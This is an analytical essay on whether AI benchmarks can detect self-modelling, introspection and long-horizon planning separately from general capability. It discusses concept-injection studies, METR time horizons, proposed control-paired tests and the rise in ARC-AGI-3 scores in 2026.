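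That would also explain why the ability was so narrow. The models could not predict features of long outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write. GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would change its answer after a challenge slightly better than Llama itself did (76.5% against 74.5%). Before the special training, GPT-4o was right only 32.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always given the most common answer. The study covered four models, too few for a useful correlation with general capability.

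Later results are mixed. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, without special training, tasks such as predicting a particular word of their next answer. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models did (*p* = 0.021). But the other models had not been trained on the answers of the model they were predicting, so this control is weaker than Binder and colleagues'. Models that did well on one task often did badly on another, which casts doubt on whether the tasks measure a single ability.

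Most studies of more consequential predictions find little or no self-advantage. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model to predict whether each would answer MMLU questions correctly. Without seeing the answers, the two predicted either model's correctness about equally well. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) asked small models which considerations their forecasts would depend on, and found an advantage of only about one percentage point for a model's own forecasts.

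In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve particular problems, then checked whether the more confident model in each pair did better. On factual questions from SQuAD the correlation was 0.037, and it disappeared among models of similar accuracy. The models' reasoning showed that mathematics had looked like an exception because reasoning models, when asked about their confidence, often solved the problem first and then reported the result. A test of self-prediction therefore has to prevent models from solving the problem before they predict, or it will measure problem-solving instead.

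### Planting a concept in the model's activations

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, tested whether models can report their internal states. The method, first published in 2025, works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Lindsey recorded the activations when a model was about to answer a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern representing bread. He then added that pattern to the model's activations while asking it whether it noticed an injected thought.

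A response counted as a success only if the model said yes, identified the concept and noticed the injection before mentioning the word, since after that it could have worked out the concept from its own output. With 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength of injection. For 50 trials, the 95% interval would be roughly 11 to 33%. In 100 trials with nothing injected, the released models never claimed to notice anything, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Injecting concepts during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't produce more yes answers, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the successes.

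Lindsey compared nine released Claude models. The two most capable, Opus 4 and 4.1, scored highest, but the other models' scores did not strongly correlate with capability. This pattern is promising for a test meant to be independent of general capability, although most of the other models' scores were low and some older models tended not to take part.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reproduced the effect in models with public weights and showed how much the score depends on elicitation. Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections at one strength. When the researchers removed the internal direction that makes the model refuse requests, it detected 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0 to 7.3%. The detection score therefore rose about sixfold with no new training. The paper also found that detection first appeared when developers trained models on pairs of better and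 worse answers. A company could therefore change the score by changing its final training, even if it wasn't trying to affect introspection.

It is also unclear what the models detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models notice a disturbance but can't reliably identify the concept. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that in Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual exactly when its activations had been altered, so its reports could reflect either. To separate the two, they added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection on these trials too, even when told to distinguish altered activations from an unusual state. Singh and colleagues could not run this control on the models Lindsey tested, which outsiders can't modify.

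Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that a related task may need very little introspection. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one it was. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they altered the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they altered a slightly later one. A simple classifier trained on the activations reached 99.1% in the first case, and even on a network with random weights it reached 37.2%, well above the 11.1% expected from guessing. The alteration is thus easy to detect from the activations, so reporting it doesn't show that a model can inspect its processing more generally.

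### The Situational Awareness Dataset

The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts three of its tasks. In the first, the model must choose which plan for persuading someone it could carry out: sending thoughtful replies or relying on its charm and beauty. In the second, it reads a text and must judge whether its answer would probably be used in an evaluation. In the third, it must identify which of two passages it wrote.

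A well-read model can pass the first task by knowing that chatbots have no bodies, and the second by knowing what tests look like. Only the task of recognising its own writing clearly requires knowledge of the particular model, and Blandfort and Pawar report that studies disagree on whether models can do this. In one study, ten models rarely beat chance. A second model should therefore answer SAD's questions about the first, and only the amount by which the first model outscores the second should count as self-modelling.

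SAD also provides evidence that self-modelling consists of separate abilities. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers, then tested them on SAD. The models improved on a task about predicting their own next words, which resembled the training, but did not improve consistently on the other tasks.

AwarenessBench gives newer scores on the adapted SAD tasks, but the newest of its 18 models are from the generation of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all the models beat random guessing on these tasks, so excessive difficulty is not the main problem. The benchmark's total score also covers reasoning about other people and about cause and effect. It ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100 and tended to be higher for more advanced models.

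### A control-paired item set

Binder and colleagues' comparison can be turned into a test that needs no fine-tuning. Suppose two models, A and B, each answer several hundred short prompts such as "Name one object you might find in a lighthouse." Each prompt then becomes three questions:

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Self | Which group would the first letter of your answer fall in: A–F, G–L, M–R or S–Z? |
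| Other model | Which group would the first letter of the other model's answer fall in? |
| Answer given | The answer was "lamp". Which group does its first letter fall in? |

Before each prediction, the predictor sees the same 40 earlier answers by the target model, whether it is predicting itself or the other model. It must reply without writing out its reasoning. The tester keeps only prompts on which each target gives an answer in the same group at least nine times out of ten, because nobody can predict an answer that keeps changing. The tester also drops any prompt if either model fails the version that supplies the answer, since that failure is a spelling problem.

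Suppose 400 prompts remain, with the invented results below. The logits in brackets are corrected for guessing among four options.

| Predictor | Predicting A | Predicting B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (−0.13) | 45% (−1.01) |
| B | 50% (−0.69) | 55% (−0.41) |

The score is the average advantage that the models have over each other when predicting themselves:

½ × [(−0.13 + 0.69) + (−0.41 + 1.01)] = 0.58

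Now suppose a new version of A is better at predicting every model. Its accuracy rises to 70% on itself and 54% on B, but the score stays at 0.58 because general skill at prediction raises both of A's results and cancels out. The effect of a target that is easy for every model to predict also cancels out. If A instead improved only at predicting itself, to 70%, the score would rise to 0.85.

The score describes the pair of models, so it can't show which one is better at modeling itself. A tester who wants to follow new models should keep B fixed. The score will then change by half as much as A's own advantage does. With 400 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 0.29, because the score combines four noisy results. Halving that margin would take about 1,600 prompts.

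Ideally, the comparison should include a close relative of A, built from the same base model. If the relative predicts A as well as A predicts itself, their shared training explains the advantage. First letters don't matter in themselves, but once the method works, testers could use the same three versions to ask whether a model would abandon a right answer or break a rule under pressure.

### Whether any measure is separate from general capability

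It is hard to establish that self-modelling has a low correlation with general capability. Li and colleagues call awareness "a distinct capability", partly because two models with nearly equal ratings on a popular chatbot ranking differed by 24.2 points on AwarenessBench. That gap is larger than the 20.3-point range they report for the full benchmark, so it may come from the smaller set of questions they also gave to people. Either way, one widely separated pair is weak evidence about the correlation across 18 models.

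Scoring can also push the correlation in either direction. AwarenessBench measures whether models know the limits of their knowledge by counting how often they correctly predict whether they can solve a problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) shows that, on such a count, a model that gets 80% of questions right and always says yes scores 80% without any self-knowledge. In the other direction, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) first found that among four models, the more accurate ones had less informative confidence, with a rank correlation of −1.00. After Cacioli corrected a bias in how his program marked answers, the correlation was −0.80 on one set of questions and zero on another.

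The best evidence that self-prediction is separate from general capability comes from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025). The paper asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, then checked how well the estimates separated successes from failures. Most models did better than chance. More capable GPT and Llama models were generally no better at this than weaker ones, although Claude models did improve with capability. But the paper did not compare each model's estimates of its own success with another model's estimates of that success. Because some tasks are hard for all models, the scores may reflect how well models judge difficulty rather than how well they know themselves.

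No published measure of self-modelling has yet been shown to be reliable, produce scores above the floor and be separate from general capability all at once. Binder and colleagues' test has the strongest control, but it needs special training and covers few models. Some models score above the floor on concept injection, but the scores depend heavily on where researchers inject the concept and on the model's post-training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but not reliable. For now, before treating a sudden rise on one of these tests as a warning, evaluators should repeat the test with fresh questions, the same elicitation and a second model as the predictor.

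## Testing long-horizon planning apart from general skill

Suppose a company asks a model to move its website to a new server, a job of several hundred steps. The model has to plan the order of the work, enter each command correctly, keep track of which pages it has moved, and revise the plan if the new server rejects a file. If half the pages go missing, a failure at any of these could be the cause, and a score that counts finished jobs can't show which.

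Planning usually means forming and revising plans. Avoiding slips and keeping track of the task are closer to general reliability, and a model that improves only at these can finish much longer tasks without planning any better.

### How small gains turn into long tasks

Long tasks work like the ten-token answers scored by exact match. If one mistake ruins the task, a model that gets each independent step right with probability *p* completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting this equal to a success rate *s* and solving for *n* gives

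*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

When each step is 99% reliable, about half of all attempts at a 69-step task succeed. At 99.9% reliability, the same success rate holds for tasks of about 693 steps. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, while a test of task length would show a tenfold increase. Task length is a poor measure of planning apart from general skill because it magnifies small improvements in accuracy that the general factor already predicts.

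*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that task length can keep growing exponentially while the gains on each step shrink. It also tests how well models carry out a plan they are given.

### Supplying the plan and the knowledge

In the experiment, the model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, it is given one or more of these words and must look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Since the model is given both the plan (the list of words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), it only has to carry out the steps and keep track of the total.

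With one word per turn and no written reasoning, five of the seven models were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, gave the right total less than half the time. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns even though the task needed no extra knowledge, so the ability to carry out a plan probably rises with general capability. That makes this test more useful as a control for planning than as a warning in itself.

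The models did worse than their first-turn accuracy suggested partly because earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. When all the invented answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of mistakes rose, they made more mistakes of their own. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

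Reasoning also let models do far more additions in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models tested could not manage more than six. These are the September 2025 results for reasoning models, with the accuracy per step that each would imply if steps were independent:

| Model | Additions at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
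| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 managed five times as many additions as its nearest competitor. A difference of 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step could produce that gap, even though it looks like a difference in kind. The model may also have found a better way to organise the sum, since the additions in a single turn don't have to be done in order.

### METR's time horizons

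The best-known measure of task length is METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model has an even chance of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that gives tenfold growth in a year. If a task consists of independent steps, raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% would produce the same increase. The paper also reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

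METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group estimated horizons on its earlier set of tasks. Skilled contractors attempted most of the tasks, and METR took the geometric mean of their successful times. Each model then made six attempts at each task. The last step was to fit a curve for each model:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *P* is the model's chance of success, α reflects the model's ability, and β shows how quickly its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The right-hand side is zero at the 50% horizon, so log₂(*t*) = α / β there.

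Time horizons are measured by how long tasks take people, which reflects how hard a task is as well as how many steps it has. A horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours or that it plans that far ahead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

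They also estimated a single ability score for each model. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. So on these tasks, the horizon is close to a general score for software work, expressed in hours.

It is less certain how closely horizons follow broader indices. Epoch AI found that benchmarks' rank correlations with the ECI ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Those benchmarks were inputs to the index, which raises the correlations. METR's horizons also cover more than six years of models, which raises their correlation further. Epoch AI's analysis doesn't include a correlation for horizons among models released close together. A correlation of 0.95 over the whole period could fall to about 0.6 within a single year just because the range of models is narrower, so the lower figure would be weak evidence that horizons measure something separate.

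Horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A 55% rise equals a little over two months of progress at the current rate, so the choice of tasks alone could put a new model that far from the trend. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set.

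Errors in the human times matter less for early warning, because an error that shifts all models together does not make one of them look unusual. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the variation between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

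Time horizons transfer poorly to other kinds of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from the ECI with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Much company work lacks the clear instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks, so the gap doesn't show that the models plan badly.

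### Why failures cluster

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that AI agents working on METR's tasks have a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. This fitted the early data well. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a new analysis had found that every model's failure rate was lower in the later stretches of long tasks.

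If *T* is a model's 50% horizon, the revised rule gives its chance of success on a task of length *t* as

0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*)

The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and declines if *k* is lower. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. With the same 50% horizon, they imply very different results on short and long tasks:

| Length of task | Constant failure rate | AI models (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
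|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The *k* of AI models had changed little even as their horizons grew. A model with a clearly lower *k* would therefore be more surprising than one with a longer horizon. But Ord warns that estimates for single models are noisy, and METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than his rule.

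The failure rate can also decline even if agents don't become more dependable as they work. Suppose a model has a high but constant failure rate on some tasks and a low constant rate on others. It will fail most of the harder tasks early, so its successes on long tasks will come mainly from the easier ones, and the combined failure rate will decline with task length. METR's data contain such a mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

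Nguyen and Fithian found that, across all 26 models, repeated attempts at the same task tended to succeed or fail together. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Running a model again on the same long task therefore adds little information, and a tester should spend the money on more tasks instead.

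### Disguised puzzles

Another way to isolate planning is to change the names in a familiar puzzle. In Blocksworld, the solver moves blocks one at a time until they form a required set of stacks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same puzzles but gives the actions unrelated names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. A conventional planning program solves both equally well because it uses only the rules. A language model that relies on familiar examples should do worse on the renamed version.

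Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati tested models on plain and disguised puzzles in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). The best conventional language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain puzzles, but no conventional model solved more than 5% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones.

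o1-preview beat Llama by 3.3 logits on the plain puzzles and by at least 3.1 on the disguised ones, although the disguised scores alone would have made the ability seem to appear almost from nothing. The gap on the disguised puzzles could be much larger, because Llama scored close to the floor on them. We therefore can't tell whether o1-preview had improved specifically at planning from unfamiliar rules or equally on both kinds of puzzle.

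### Businesses and games

Simulated businesses test all four demands together. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in February 2025, a model runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Its score is the value of the business at the end. None of these jobs is difficult by itself. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed. Models forgot orders or misread delivery dates, and sometimes drifted into irrelevant activity from which they rarely recovered.

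These breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the model's context window filling up, so a larger window might not have prevented them. Many look like failures to keep track of state or to revise a plan. A tester can't distinguish these failures from poor business planning by looking at the final profit, but often can by reading the record of a run. The tester could count forgotten orders to measure tracking, and count the days a model takes to respond to a late delivery to measure plan revision.

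*YC-Bench*, by He, Jain and colleagues, makes the planning problem harder. An agent runs a startup for a simulated year, over hundreds of turns, with incomplete information and some clients who act against its interests. Early mistakes compound, which makes the test realistic. But compounding also gives the test the same weakness as raw length, because a slightly more careful model can end the year with far more money.

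Games provide clearer rules and an exact record of every decision. On 14 October 2026, Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen of Epoch AI published results from SpireClimb, a benchmark based on the card game Slay the Spire and its sequel. The player builds a deck while fighting through a tower, and a single defeat ends the run. Like the board game behind EBR-bench, the Slay the Spire games combine long-term strategy with turn-by-turn play. Frontier models could barely win a few months earlier, but in these results they won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

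Those win rates are not adjusted for general capability, so a rise shared by several models within a few months could come largely from the general factor. The difficulty settings partly control for this, since the rules and interface stay the same. But harder settings also leave less room for mistakes, so a higher win rate there could come from either more careful play or better long-term planning.

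### Fixing step difficulty and varying length

A small set of generated puzzles could separate those two kinds of improvement. In this proposal, a courier must cross a building through locked doors that can't be reopened from the other side. Coloured keys lie in some of the rooms, and the courier can carry only two at a time. Every step is equally simple, whether the courier goes through a door, picks up a key or drops one. After each step, the program shows the model the full map, the courier's position and the keys in hand. It removes earlier messages, so the prompt doesn't grow with the task and the model can't condition on its own mistakes.

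The puzzles have 10, 20, 40 or 80 steps, and each length comes in three versions:

- **Plan supplied.** The model receives the correct list of steps and only has to carry them out.
- **Separate puzzles.** The model receives no plan, but each key opens a door in the same ten-step stretch of the building.
- **Linked puzzle.** The model receives no plan, and it must save some keys for doors several stretches later.

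The separate puzzles are necessary because errors in short-range planning compound, just as errors in single steps do. METR similarly says that 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems are not a 1,000-hour task, since they could be split among many people. In the linked puzzle, a wrong choice in the second room may not matter until the sixtieth step, so nobody can solve its parts separately.

Suppose an existing model is 99% reliable on each step. When given the plan, it completes 0.99⁸⁰, or 45%, of the 80-step puzzles. It has a 95% chance of planning each ten-step stretch correctly, so when it must plan eight separate stretches itself, it completes them all 30% of the time. It saves the right keys in 40% of the linked puzzles, and so solves 12% of them. The table compares it with three hypothetical successors, each improved in only one respect.

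| Model | Plan supplied | Separate puzzles | Linked puzzle | Linked ÷ separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 45% | 30% | 12% | 0.40 |
| More reliable (99.5% per step) | 67% | 44% | 18% | 0.40 |
| Better at short plans (98% per stretch) | 45% | 38% | 15% | 0.40 |
| Plans further ahead (right keys 60% of the time) | 45% | 30% | 18% | 0.60 |

The more reliable model and the one that plans further ahead both score 18% on linked puzzles, up from 12%. If success with the supplied plan rises and the ratio in the last column stays the same, only reliability has improved. If the ratio rises, the model has become better at planning ahead. A ratio works better here than a difference in logits because success on the linked puzzle is the product of several probabilities, and dividing cancels the ones the two versions share.

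The other lengths provide a check. Ten-step puzzles have only one stretch, so the linked and separate versions are the same and the ratio should be 1. The ratio should then fall as puzzles get longer, but more slowly for a model that plans further ahead. The supplied-plan scores also show whether steps are independent. If they are, a model that succeeds on 90% of ten-step puzzles should succeed on about 43% of 80-step ones. A much lower result would mean that errors become more likely as the task goes on, while a much higher one would mean that the model recovers from some mistakes or that some buildings are easier than others.

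Distinguishing a ratio of 0.40 from one of 0.60 takes many puzzles. With 400 different puzzles in each version, the 95% intervals would be about 0.29–0.54 and 0.46–0.78, which overlap. With 1,000, they would narrow to about 0.33–0.49 and 0.51–0.71 and no longer overlap. The larger test would take up to 240,000 steps per model at the longest length alone, which is practical only because each step is short.

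Two further versions could test the remaining demands, tracking and revision. The tracking version would supply the plan but stop displaying the courier's position and keys. The revision version would block a door halfway through and leave another route open. Its control is a fresh puzzle that starts from the same position with the door already blocked. A model that solves the fresh puzzle but fails after the interruption can plan the new route but has trouble giving up the old plan.

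The tester would have to prevent the model from running code, because a short search program can solve these puzzles without the model planning any moves itself. Some puzzles should use invented words for keys and doors, in case developers start training on similar puzzles. Before using the ratio for warnings, the tester would need to check its correlation with the general factor on several dozen models of similar age, since better models may plan further ahead.

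## Two tests that stayed near zero and then jumped in 2026

Two game benchmarks from 2026 provide the most direct evidence on whether an unusual test can give early warning, because evaluators published poor results on both only months before models did well. Leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, when it launched in March. On EBR-bench, Epoch AI's test built on the board game Earthborne Rangers, models played moderately well from the start, but their improvement with practice stayed near zero.

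### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to measure progress towards general intelligence. Each of its 135 games shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge from training would help as little as possible, according to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

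ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans score 100% therefore means that at least some people can solve each game, but OpenAI later estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with a typical person who completed the level:

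level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that clears only the first two scores 20% if it is as efficient as a person and 2.2% if it needs three times as many actions. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human number of actions, so a model that finished every level just inside that limit would score about 4%.

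A score near zero could therefore come from many slow successes, but replays of the games suggest that it usually didn't. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 replays and reasoning records from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often noticed that a key rotated an object but didn't work out why that mattered. They mistook new games for Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes they cleared the first level with a wrong theory of the game, kept it, and got stuck on the second level.

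### From under 1% to 62.7%

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, with 0.50%. Its successor Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5% at the start of June. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory features.

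The scores rose so steeply partly because a model tends to understand a game either fully or not at all. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that once a leading model grasps the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra, with OpenAI's memory features, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models could finish the games, so once again the experts' explanation of a weakness did not hold up.

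The models' descriptions of the games changed more gradually than their scores. ARC Prize noted in its June thread on Opus 4.8 that the model treated the games as objects and systems, while its predecessor had treated them as pictures. Opus 5 wrote equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Astra invented a shorthand for its plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Someone reading these notes in June might have expected higher scores, but ARC Prize already knew each model's score when it interpreted the notes.

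### How much of the jump came from the harness

OpenAI questioned the low scores in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and old material was summarised instead of deleted, which is called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

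The model was the same in both tests, so OpenAI had shown that the official score understated what Sol could do. But we can't compare Sol's 38.3% directly with Opus 5's 30.16%, which came from ARC Prize's semi-private games. ARC Prize has also been inconsistent about which set is harder, calling the public games easier in its paper but harder in its current testing policy. Sol scored higher on the public games, at least with the official harness, getting 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

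Chollet's reply, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, was that a harness built for the benchmark was unfair but that general settings available to every customer were acceptable. ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
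| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the memory features, the amount of reasoning hardly affected scores. Without them, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and, oddly, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. That may be noise, because ARC Prize runs each configuration only once.

The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is a very large improvement in under two months, and the harness can't explain it. Many people instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which combines a change of model with a change of harness.

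Readers of ARC Prize's *Results* page could easily make the same mistake, because it lists a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each model without naming the harness. It shows 99.95% for GPT-6 and more than 96% for five later models, but readers can't tell how many of those five scores came from the standard harness.

### Strong on ARC-AGI-2, weak on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, also tests whether a model can find an unfamiliar rule. It shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model must work out how to turn the first grid of each pair into the second. There is nothing to explore, and the goal is clear. Some models with similar scores on this test had very different scores on ARC-AGI-3:

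| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.4% |

ARC-AGI-3 may be a harder test of the same ability as ARC-AGI-2, although these pairs make it look as though it measures something separate. The results page lists 19 models with scores on both tests, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.89. No model below 83% on ARC-AGI-2 scored much above 10% on ARC-AGI-3. A harder test of the same ability would produce this pattern too, because models would start to score on it only when they had nearly mastered the easier one.

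The last two models in the table are the best evidence for a separate ability, because they came out within six weeks of each other and neither was near the top of ARC-AGI-2. But a difference in harness could explain a gap of 70 points, since Astra's scores with the two harnesses differed by 80 points at low reasoning effort.

ARC-AGI-3 was not clearly independent of general capability before the jump either. Ten models released between February and July have both an ECI value and an ARC-AGI-3 score from ARC Prize's ordinary testing. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.76, although seven of the ten models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. With so few models, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.25 to 0.94. The benchmark therefore never met the definition of an orthogonal test, and its history mainly shows what happens when scores on a hard test rise from near zero.

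### Whether ARC-AGI-1 alone identified reasoning models

ARC Prize bases its case for these benchmarks partly on the first one, ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet introduced in 2019. It uses easier grid puzzles of the same kind as ARC-AGI-2. Language models did badly on it for years while their scores on other tests rose. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December of that year, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation.

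The paper on ARC-AGI-3 calls ARC-AGI-1 "the only benchmark to precisely identify" the arrival of this kind of reasoning. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) goes further and claims that the earlier benchmarks "predicted" major breakthroughs.

Scores on other tests had already risen sharply before the o3 result. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 74% of the problems on a national mathematics competition exam, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. In programming contests, o1 placed at the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o at the 11th. That autumn, o1-preview also did much better than conventional models on the disguised Blocksworld puzzles.

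The ECI also shows the change. In Epoch AI's data, the best model in June 2024 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. OpenAI's o1-mini reached 136.6 on 12 September, a gain that would have taken more than a year at the earlier rate of 6 points a year. Since then, the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI calculated these values later, so nobody could have seen the index jump in 2024, but the mathematics and programming scores were public at the time.

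ARC-AGI-1 therefore did not give the first sign of reasoning models, and other tests also detected them, but its result was easier to interpret. A better mathematics score might have come from more training on mathematics, whereas years of larger models and more data had barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1.

Even that advantage was limited, because systems without general reasoning could also do fairly well. A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won the 2020 competition with about 20%, and a 2024 entry that trained further on each puzzle reached 53.5%. The advantage also faded as developers gained experience with the format. The top competition score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), and by April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 85%. ARC Prize believes that leading models had by then trained on similar puzzles, by accident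 or on purpose. One sign was that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it.

### Practice without improvement

EBR-bench was designed more like an early-warning test. Epoch AI wanted to know whether a model could learn a job by doing it, so it chose an obscure game that models were unlikely to have learned in training. Players explore a wilderness over five in-game days and can complete up to 21 objectives. In the first version, a model played the game 10 or 30 times in a row, could keep notes, and was told that only the last fifth of its games would count.

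*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, Epoch AI's report of 1 July 2026, found that models' scores stayed flat however often they played. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level. An experienced human player completed 20 objectives.

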